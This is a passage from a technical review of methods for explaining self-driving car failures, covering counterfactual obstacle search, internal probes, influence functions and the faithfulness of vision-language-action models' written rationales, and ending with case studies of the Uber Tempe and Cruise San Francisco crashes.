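- N is a necessary explanation if F(V without N) = 0 and F(V without M) = 1 for every smaller set M within N.

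The June study dealt only with sufficient explanations. In October, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) added necessary ones in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. In their example, the car hits obstacle 6.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
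| All except 1 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

The sets {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are both sufficient explanations. Obstacles 1 and 3 are interchangeable, like the two matches in the forest, so removing one of them does not prevent the crash, but removing both does. This makes {1, 3} a necessary explanation and gives each of the two obstacles a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but trivially. In their experiments, Yaacov and colleagues always left the obstacle that the car had hit in place.

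A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a failure. They can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and rearrange the others to create many new scenes for testing a corrected version of the software, which is valuable when crashes are rare. But the same set does little to show how to avoid the crash, since removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it. The set {1, 3} shows which obstacles to change, although those two alone cannot reproduce the crash.

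Adding an obstacle to a scene can prevent a crash, for instance by making the car steer to the other side earlier. If this never happened, engineers who knew every sufficient explanation could work out the necessary ones, because each would be a minimal set with at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation. Kelly and Chockler found a similar effect in an image classifier. The classifier labelled a whole photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label to a small part of it, but restoring at most 20 more pixels to that part changed the label to a kind of newt. Engineers therefore need to re-run every scene built around a sufficient explanation, and to search for necessary explanations separately.

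Two experts can also give different sufficient explanations of the same crash and both be right. In theory, a crash with 15 obstacles could have as many as 6,435 such explanations. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows why it is worth finding more than one. A classifier had correctly labelled a photograph "tennis racket". Two of the explanations contained part of the racket, but a third consisted of part of the player's shorts. The classifier was slightly more confident when given only the shorts (0.25) than only part of the racket (about 0.23). An engineer who stopped after the first explanation could have missed this fault.

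### The responsibility-guided search

Fifteen obstacles form 32,768 subsets, and testing each one takes a simulated drive. Both studies therefore use estimated degrees of responsibility to decide what to try first. The search for a necessary explanation has six steps:

1. Run the original scene and list the obstacles that the car detected.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles, for example 50 different groups, and re-run the drive each time.
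3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, but discard any group that contains a smaller one on the list.
4. Give each obstacle a score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it. Obstacles in none of the groups score zero.
5. Remove the obstacle with the highest score, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
6. Test the subsets of the removed obstacles to find the smallest one that still changes the outcome.

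Suppose removing {A, B}, {A, B, C} or {D, E, G} changes the outcome. Step 3 discards {A, B, C} because removing A and B was enough. A and B then score 1/2 each; D, E and G score 1/3 each; and C scores zero. Step 5 removes A, then A and B together, and finds the answer in two runs. The scores are estimates from a random sample, but a bad estimate only slows the search, because steps 5 and 6 check every candidate in the simulator.

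The search for a sufficient explanation uses the same scores. In step 5 it starts with none of the detected obstacles on the track and adds them in order of score until the original crash recurs.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the search for sufficient explanations on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The median explanation contained two to three obstacles. The guided search found explanations as small as those from an exhaustive search in every case, but only when it included step 6. Without that step, the median sizes ranged from 5 to 9.5 obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including the random samples.

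| Obstacles | Exhaustive | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The exhaustive search needed only 1,152 runs for 15 obstacles because the car had often crashed before detecting them all. With 200 samples, the guided search reduced this by about two thirds, to 399. With only 6 or 9 obstacles, taking 200 samples needed more runs than trying every subset. With 100 samples, the ranking for 15 obstacles was so inaccurate that step 6 had too many subsets to test, and the guided search lost its advantage. Each median comes from only eight crashes, so the exact figures could easily differ in another sample.

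In the much larger October study, Yaacov and colleagues used twelve track configurations in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, with 100 crashes in each. The scenes had 15 to 19 obstacles, and the car detected all of them before crashing. For every combination of track and number of obstacles, the guided search for necessary explanations, with 50 samples, needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search. It saved between 5 and 78 per cent of the runs, but no more than 28 per cent in MetaDrive.

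### Comparison with DeCaF and random search

Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary explanations help to find a counterfactual, which here means a scene close to the original in which the car avoids the crash. Their method uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations. In the remaining runs, it randomly moves the obstacles in those explanations and leaves all the others in place.

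One competitor was DeCaF, which Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) introduced in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*. DeCaF first runs many tests on a simulated control system and trains a model to predict which inputs lead to failure. It then looks for a passing input close to the failing one, checks it in the simulator, and derives a readable rule from the changes that worked. For a cruise control system that got too close to the car ahead, the rule could be that the car ahead must not slow at more than 0.5 metres per second squared during the first five seconds.

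Ghazal and colleagues call the trained predictor a "causal model", but also write that it captures correlations. The evidence about causes comes from the check in the simulator. On three simulated systems, the best version of DeCaF found a change that worked for an average of 82 per cent of failures.

Avoiding the crash was easier in LiteRacer than in MetaDrive. With 400 runs in LiteRacer, random search and the method based on necessary explanations succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. With 200 runs on MetaDrive's straight road with 19 obstacles, the method based on necessary explanations found a solution for 15 of 20 crashes, compared with 7 for random search and 6 for DeCaF. The explanation-based method's new scenes were also closer to the original than DeCaF's in 74 of 75 settings.

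Random search is a more informative comparison than DeCaF, which Ghazal and colleagues designed for signals that vary over time, such as throttle and brake commands, rather than for the positions of obstacles. In the success rates, a necessary explanation only has to prevent the original failure, so a collision with a different obstacle counts as a changed outcome. An engineer who wants a safe scene must therefore check for other crashes as well.

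### Learned models and generated scenes

Other researchers used a learned model in place of the driving system. Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars*, simulated drives in CARLA with different settings, such as whether the brakes worked and how far the obstacle detector could see. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict which settings lead to an accident. A second program searched for similar settings for which the forest predicted no accident. In one example, the car would not have hit a street barrier if its detector had been working with a range of 44 metres.

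This explains the random forest's behaviour, and the car's only as far as the forest imitates the car correctly. In one test with a stationary obstacle, an accident-free drive already in the data also had settings closer to the original than the ones the method proposed, so the method had not found the smallest change.

Lusvarghi and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 simulated scenes to estimate how far each object shifts Autoware's planned path. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, and its typical error is half a metre. That speed is useful in a moving car, but investigators have time after a crash to add the object to the simulation and measure its effect directly.

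Such measurements need a margin for noise. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded how the plans of a neural network called PlanT 2.0 changed. Listing the same objects in a different order could also change the planned speed, but 99 per cent of those changes did not exceed 2 metres per second, so they ignored speed changes below that threshold. They used the results to check the network's attention scores, which measure how strongly it draws on each object. When two objects mattered, the scores identified only about 48 per cent of them. However, removing one object at a time fails with the two approaching cars at the junction, so some objects that this test classed as irrelevant may have been over-determined causes.

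*CounterScene* (2026) works in the opposite direction and turns a safe recorded scene into a crash. In one recording, a vehicle from a side road gave way to the automated car. The program identified this vehicle as the reason the scene was safe. It then generated a version in which the vehicle merged without giving way, and the two collided. Changing a road user's behaviour is often more realistic than deleting the road user. But the method produces hypothetical crashes, so it is more useful for testing a car than for explaining a real accident.

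*ACAV* (2024) looks for faulty events inside the software instead of objects in the scene. For one simulated accident of the Apollo system, it cut a 17-second recording to the 4 relevant seconds and attributed the crash to wrong predictions, a bad planning decision and skidding. This result answers question 2, which a list of obstacles cannot do.

### From the test track to the road

The two studies by the London and Rice team used stationary obstacles. Removing one leaves the others in place, so the mask can treat each obstacle as independent. On a real road, removing a car also changes how the drivers behind it behave, so a changed outcome may be due to their simulated reactions rather than the missing car.

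Many causes are not objects, so an engineer cannot remove them from the scene like an obstacle. In the dusk accident, the important factors may have been the poor light and the colour of the woman's coat. The mask could include a variable for each, but someone would first have to think of them and choose neutral values, such as daylight and a light grey coat.

The mask also has no variables for what happens between the scene and the crash, so it cannot distinguish pre-emption from over-determination. In the example of the van and the hedge, with the woman left in place, removing either object alone changes nothing, but removing both prevents the error. Each therefore gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the cameras never recorded the hedge. The rule about detected objects excludes the hedge, but the search then finds that removing the van makes no difference. Elimelech and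 colleagues acknowledge that a model that followed the order of events would be more accurate, but it would make explanations much harder to compute.

A more immediate problem is that the method assumes the same scene always produces the same outcome, which many driving simulators do not guarantee. Suppose the original crash recurs in only 80 per cent of runs, and an engineer removes 15 irrelevant obstacles one at a time, with one run for each. The probability that at least one removal appears to prevent the crash is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 per cent. Repeating every run ten times would make such errors much rarer, but would increase the number of runs from 399 to almost 4,000. The method also needs a scene to re-run. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) makes this point about ROCAS, and it applies equally to the search for obstacles.

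Whether an object counts as a cause can depend on how the investigator defines the failure. Suppose that without the van, and with no hedge behind it, the car would have hit the woman at 10 km/h instead of 24. The van was a cause if the failure is a collision with her above 20 km/h, but not if it is any collision with her. An investigator should therefore define the failure before starting the search and report the definition with the result.

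Even if all these conditions hold, the search returns only a list of objects. The set {1, 3} does not show whether the network steered too far to avoid obstacle 1 or failed to react to it. Removing the billboard would establish that it caused the braking, but the network could have responded to the printed sign's shape, its colour or the word on it. Engineers can test each of these features by editing the billboard. To find out how the network combined them to detect a stop sign, they have to examine its internal computation.

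## Explanations from the model's internals, training and stated reasons

An engineer who has a network's weights, its earlier state and the recorded input can recalculate every internal value that led to an output. These values may help to answer question 3, if someone can work out what they represent. Answering question 4, why the developers built or trained the network to respond this way, involves examining the training examples. Some recent driving models also output a written reason for each action. This would be the most convenient explanation, but it may have little to do with what the car does.

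### Reading the internal state

The simplest way to interpret internal values is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact about the scene from them. Suppose a layer of the network has only two values, h₁ and h₂, and the probe reports a pedestrian whenever

0.6 × h₁ + 0.8 × h₂ > 0

If h₁ is 1 and h₂ is −1, the sum is −0.2 and the probe's output is "no pedestrian". Engineers fit the numbers 0.6 and 0.8 to many labelled scenes without changing the driving network.

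Engineers could partly answer question 2 for an end-to-end system by using one probe per layer. If the images from the dusk accident produced a clear pedestrian signal in the early layers but not in the later ones, the network lost the information between them. If the signal was still present in the last layer, the car failed to brake for some other reason.

Some facts are easy to predict from the input alone, so a probe may succeed without relying on the network's processing. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second probe on the raw input and counted only the difference between the two probes' performance. They studied three driving models. One imitates recorded drivers, one learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. All three receive the positions of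 vehicles instead of camera images. The probes predicted which square of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

In the first two models, the signal for the other vehicle in a collision became strong only in the last second before the impact. This was too late to stop, since a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 1.7 seconds. The finding suggests that these models often crashed because they predicted the danger late, not because they ignored a correct prediction. But it is an average over many collisions and doesn't establish the cause of any one of them. The squares were also 12.5 metres wide, so a pedestrian could step from the pavement into the car's path while staying in the same square.

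### Changing the internal state

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Engineers can test whether the network uses it by changing the internal values and running the rest of the network. In the example above, adding the probe's own numbers to h₁ and h₂ changes them from 1 and −1 to 1.6 and −0.2. The sum rises to 0.8, and the probe now indicates a pedestrian. If the planned path then includes braking, the planning part responds to this signal.

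Jeon and colleagues made such changes to the predicted position of another vehicle. In most of the 181 scenes they moved it into the car's path, and in 34 they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART, slightly over 60 per cent each time. However, they read the plan from a later layer with another probe, so the experiment did not show that the car would have driven differently.

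An artificial change may also put the network into a state that no real scene would produce, just as a grey rectangle in a camera image can itself affect the network's response. Engineers can check for this by adding a random change of the same size. If the random change shifts the plan as much as the original one did, the original result is not evidence of how the network responds to pedestrians.

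### Concepts that nobody specified in advance

Engineers can probe only for things they think of. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the driving network's internal values x from a set of features:

x ≈ D × z

Each column of D is one feature, a pattern of internal values, and the entries of z measure how strongly each feature is active. Training forces most entries of z to be zero, so a few features account for each scene. This helps because a single unit of the original network often responds to several unrelated things. Engineers then try to name each feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly.

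*Driving the Wrong Way* applied this method to GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths on criteria such as progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights. Some features responded to a car ahead, and others to yellow markings at left turns. One of the "car ahead" features also affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights. A planner that relies on this link could behave well at most junctions and fail at an empty one.

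Switching off three features that seemed harmful raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. Part of this gain only reversed a drop caused by the autoencoder, since the original planner scored 0.524 without it. The altered planner also made less progress, so it was safer partly because it drove more cautiously. The experiment shows that the three features affected the planner's driving, but it doesn't confirm any interpretation of them, and many features have no clear meaning.

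*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a planner with a single front camera. Groups of features matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) in 98.3 per cent of scenes. The planner receives the intended route as an input, which makes this result less impressive.

Their other test is more relevant to an accident. They edited camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured how much harder the planner braked. If these features carried the influence of the red light, those that rose when it appeared should also have increased braking when amplified. The two effects had the same direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation was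 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking, which is too weak a link for an investigator to explain a crash.

### From a decision back to the training examples

To find out whether a training example contributed to an error, developers could remove it, train the network again and see whether the error disappears. Doing this for each of 100,000 recorded drives would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained network:

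influence of z on Q = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here z is the training example, ℓ is the network's error on it, and Q is the output to explain, such as the score for "post". The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the error on that example changes with the weights θ. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training error, and its inverse determines how far the weights shift in response to the example. The gradient ∇Q then converts this shift into a change in the output.

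Suppose a controller learns one number θ, the distance at which to brake for an unclear shape, from five demonstrations of 40, 40, 40, 40 and 15 metres. If the error on a demonstration y is ½(θ − y)², training sets θ to the average, 35 metres. The gradient for the last demonstration is 35 − 15 = 20, and H is 1. Removing this demonstration lowers its weight in the average from one fifth to zero, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 20/5 = 4 metres. Retraining without it gives 40 metres, a rise of 5. The estimate improves as the number of examples grows.

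H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it would have a trillion entries, and programs have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely exactly true of a large network.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, tested whether such scores can find bad examples. They added faulty demonstrations to the training data of small controllers for six tasks, including balancing a pendulum and heating a building. Their version of influence functions gives extra weight to safety violations and early mistakes, and it separated faulty from sound demonstrations better than the ordinary version in 18 of 24 settings. In the heating task, with 10 per cent of the data faulty, it ranked a faulty demonstration above a sound one 92 per cent of the time, compared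 with 50 per cent for the ordinary version. But the networks had only two layers of 64 units, none of the tasks involved road traffic, and the results varied widely between training runs in some settings.

In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to large end-to-end planners. They scored simulated drives by how much adding each one to the training data should help a particular planner. Adding the best-scoring quarter of the drives raised the planner DiffusionDrive from 84.8 to 88.3 points on a standard test, while adding a random quarter raised it to 85.7. When they removed groups of drives and retrained the planner, the scores correctly predicted the direction of the change. This is good evidence that the scores work for large groups of drives, but an accident investigator needs to link a few examples to a single error.

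The rankings of the same drives varied greatly between planners, so investigators would have to calculate the scores for the exact network in the car, and only the manufacturer has both the weights and the training data. PAD also includes only the weights that produce the path and treats the rest of the network as fixed. If the dusk accident began with a mistake in the layers that process the images, the calculation would miss it.

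A more basic difficulty is that the error may result from examples missing from the training data. If the data contained no pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, the error cannot be traced to any existing image. Engineers could instead estimate how adding such images would have changed the score for "post", then check the estimate by retraining the network with them. A large effect would be evidence that missing data is part of the answer to question 4. To learn why the developers never collected the images, investigators would need their documents and testimony.

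### Removing an agent's bad experiences

For a very simple driving agent, it is possible to do the calculation exactly. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, traced the decisions of an agent that learned to drive a 232-metre loop in the CARLA simulator, with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The agent has no neural network. It stores its experience in a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and picks the action with the highest value. Seven coarse measurements, such as speed and the distance to the nearest object, define the situation. After each action during training, the program updated one entry:

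Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r is positive for progress and negative for hazards, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum covers the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how much the entry changes, and γ = 0.98 makes later rewards count slightly less.

Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they could repeat the training exactly, with or without the bad experiences, such as leaving the road or driving too close to an object. One reduced agent skipped these updates, and another kept them without the penalties. On the full route, the complete agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither reduced agent reached it from any. The bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates at this stage, and no agent was trained with the same number of ordinary updates removed, so part of the drop may be due to the amount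 of training removed.

The local explanations come from three of the six training stages. In 143 cases from these stages, the complete agent succeeded and a reduced one failed. In 140 of them, the failing agent's last ten decisions included at least one where the complete agent would have acted differently. Without duplicates, there were 47 such decisions. For 46 of them, the search found a group of bad experiences that kept the complete agent from making the failing choice. When the program removed the group, or only its penalties, the agent chose the failing action. For 25 of the 47 decisions, changing a single experience was enough to change the agent's choice.

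One example gives a clear answer to question 4. The complete agent braked and steered left where a reduced agent accelerated straight ahead and left the road. In training episode 435, the complete agent had also accelerated straight ahead and left the road. With that experience in the log, the value of braking and steering left was 6.14 higher than that of accelerating. Removing only the penalty from the experience reduced the difference to 0.48, and removing the whole experience made the value of accelerating 1.49 higher.

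Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed a decision. But removing ordinary experiences of the failing action changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so the bad ones were not always the whole explanation. Many choices were nearly tied, which made them easy to reverse.

Irfan and colleagues then let the reduced agents drive up to the decision in question before handing control to the complete agent. It reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs, and in none when they had removed the explaining experiences. In the other six runs, the handover came too late to keep the car on the road.

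These results do not carry over to large neural networks. In a table, each experience changes one entry, and its effect spreads only through later updates of situations that lead to that entry's situation. Each example used to train a network changes weights that also affect the response to many other scenes, and researchers have no comparable log that would let them repeat the training without that example using little computation. The study also explains why a successful agent avoided a mistake, while an accident investigator usually wants to know why a car made one.

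### Reasons that accompany an action

A vision-language-action model combines camera images with a language model and produces both a driving path and text, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Whether such a rationale can be faithful depends partly on when and how the model generates it.

If a program writes the rationale after the action, the text cannot have influenced the action. It may still be right, but only if the program has reliable access to what happened inside the driving network. If the rationale comes first, the model can use it as an input when planning the path. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, some designs appear to work this way but generate the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text.

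Even where the model uses the text, it may still plan mostly from the images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action, since a model's reasoning can do the first without the second. Under the paper's strict definition, a rationale is faithful only if any change to one of its steps carries through to the action and the images affect the planned path only through the rationale.

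### Changing the rationale

The most direct test of a rationale is to rewrite it and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four driving models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They kept the images the same and replaced the model's text, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any new wording can change a language model's output, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. For comparison, they blanked out the camera images.

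The table gives the average distance in metres between the original path and the new one. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side (left or right) given in the rationale.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
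| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

Reversing the decision in ORION's text changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did. In AutoVLA, deleting the text had a larger effect than changing its decision, so the presence of text mattered more than its content. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 was the model most responsive to content, but a false decision still shifted its path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

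Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written rationale had almost no effect on its planned path, so the model did not need the text to arrive at its usual path. Replacing the rationale with a false one, however, could pull the path away from what the images suggested. This resembles the forest fire with two matches, because text and images normally favour the same action and either may be enough to produce it. If an investigator rewrites the text and the plan changes, this shows that the text can influence the plan, but does not show that it determined the plan in the accident.

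In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory rationales in only one scene and found no effect. A result from one scene does not conflict with a modest average effect over hundreds of scenes.

The last column measures how often the path agrees with the stated direction, not how much the stated direction influences the path. On a second data set, AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, even though rewriting the decision barely moved the path there either. Its text describes fairly well where the car will go but has little effect on it. Alpamayo-1.5's rate of 46 per cent is no better than chance. The measure may understate agreement for small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left around a lorry on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it was heading. But a stated direction that does not predict the side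 on which the path ends is poor evidence about the car's behaviour.

### Changing the cause

A faithful rationale should also change when the cause of the action changes. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove objects named in the rationales, then ran three of the models again. In the 425 prepared cases, the new rationales no longer treated the object as present, but the new path did not always match the new rationale.

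This test is fairly easy to pass, because a model only has to stop mentioning something it can no longer detect. The test also cannot reveal causes that the rationale left out. If a car braked for a van but its rationale mentioned only a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian would not show that the van was the cause. Engineers would have to search for the objects that affect the car's path, as in the previous section, and compare them with those in the rationale.

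Foutter and colleagues instead added causes, using an image generator to insert hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases and its path in 15.4 per cent, but both were appropriate, and for the same reason, in only 4.6 per cent. In one scene the text stated that the car would yield to a cyclist, but the path involved steering without slowing down. A model they had trained to give consistent reasons reached 7.6 per cent on this joint measure, an advantage of about two scenes. None of the models had been trained on generated images, which may have lowered all the scores.

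On about 20,000 ordinary scenes from German roads, the same training had a clearer effect. Foutter and colleagues checked whether the scene supported the description, the description supported the justification, and so on down to the path. All the links held in 27.7 per cent of cases after basic training, 43.4 per cent after further training for accurate paths, and 61.4 per cent after training that also rewarded consistency. The judge was Gemini, a language model whose labels had also been used to train the program that gave the rewards, so the gain may partly reflect how Gemini judges consistency. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could write a coherent rationale and compute its path in some other way.

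Models that answer questions about a scene well do not necessarily produce accurate paths either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the models' paths (r = −0.1), but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

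### Does a single pass remove the mismatch?

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, argue that a model should produce its action and its rationale in the same pass through the network, which "eliminates potential mismatches". They worry that a separate explanation program can fall behind when developers update the driving software. A single model solves that problem because the text and the action come from the same weights and images.

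Generating an explanation alongside a driving action does not make the explanation faithful, as the design of XYZ-Drive, a system built by Patapati and colleagues, illustrates. One internal token, labelled "act", determines the steering and speed, and another, labelled "reason", starts the written explanation. The two share most of the network, but nothing forces them to use the same information. The reported training objective rewards accurate and smooth driving and penalises collisions, but has no term for agreement between text and action. The researchers measured successful trips, path length and collisions, but did not test the explanations.

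In XYZ-Drive, the stated reason can conflict with the car's action because a separate collision monitor overrides the model's command when an impact seems imminent. The car might then brake hard while the text from the same moment gives a reason for driving on. An investigator would need the rationale, the model's original command and the override logged separately, because the text could at best explain the original command, which the car never carried out.

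## What investigations of real malfunctions have established

In the real cases described here, investigators and companies worked from logs, video and re-runs of the software. No public finding in these cases rests on a heat map, a search over the objects in a scene or a probe of a network's internal values. With a modular system, logs, video and re-runs can explain much of a malfunction, as two older cases from Arizona and California show.

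### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph (72 km/h) speed limit, where there was no crosswalk. The software was driving. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene, was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

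The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, had far more data than an event data recorder would have stored. Uber gave it data from the whole trip, which included about 39 minutes on public roads, and video from inside and outside the car. At the board's request, Uber also played back the sensor data, and the investigators used the output to build a timeline.

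| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Forecast of her path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
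| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; a warning sounds |

The woman becomes visible on the forward-facing video only about two seconds before the impact. An investigator who had only the video would have concluded that the car had far less warning than it did. The video also made the road look darker than it was, as NTSB investigators found when they visited the site at the same time of night.

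The software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, leaving only one, which is not enough to tell whether an object is moving. Objects classed as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. The woman walked steadily across the road while the software repeatedly forecast that she would stay where she was or travel along the left lane.

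When the software did detect an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could have caused unnecessary violent manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software only sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

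The wrong forecasts mattered more than the delay. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Even if it had started braking at once, it would have needed more than a second to reach full braking within Uber's limits, and would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h instead of 63. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits, so a correct forecast at that moment would have prevented the crash.

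The answer to question 2 is therefore mainly the prediction stage, followed by the rule for emergency braking. Question 3 has a clear answer for the prediction stage, because an explicit rule discarded the earlier positions, but only a partial answer for the classifications. The NTSB found that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. That finding does not explain why the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and other.

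Investigators answered question 4 in unusual detail. They learned about the fear of false alarms and also why Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands from the two systems. The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) quotes this finding in full. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture.

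Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to brake without the one-second delay, and to brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. When the NTSB asked what difference these changes would have made, Uber ran the new version, from September 2018, on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact.

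A replay like this is valid until the new software first acts differently, and at that point the car would still have had almost twice the distance it needed to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the new version would have avoided this crash. But Uber ran the test itself, and the report mentions no outside supervision. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change would have prevented the crash. Later road testing added little evidence, because Uber resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

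### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The second car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. It hit her as well, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. Then it moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

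Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. The recorded data allowed a second-by-second account, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the robotaxi's software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and that the robotaxi slowed slightly just before the impact.

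The malfunction came afterwards. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's report, as the woman fell, most of her body except her legs dropped out of view of the lidar object detection. The software then classified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the kerb, so it drove on at 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with the woman underneath.

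Exponent found two further errors. The software had misjudged the car's location and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The left wide-angle camera also showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Correcting any one of the three errors might have kept the car from moving. Engineers could test this by replacing one output at a time in a re-simulation. None of the corrections would have prevented the first impact.

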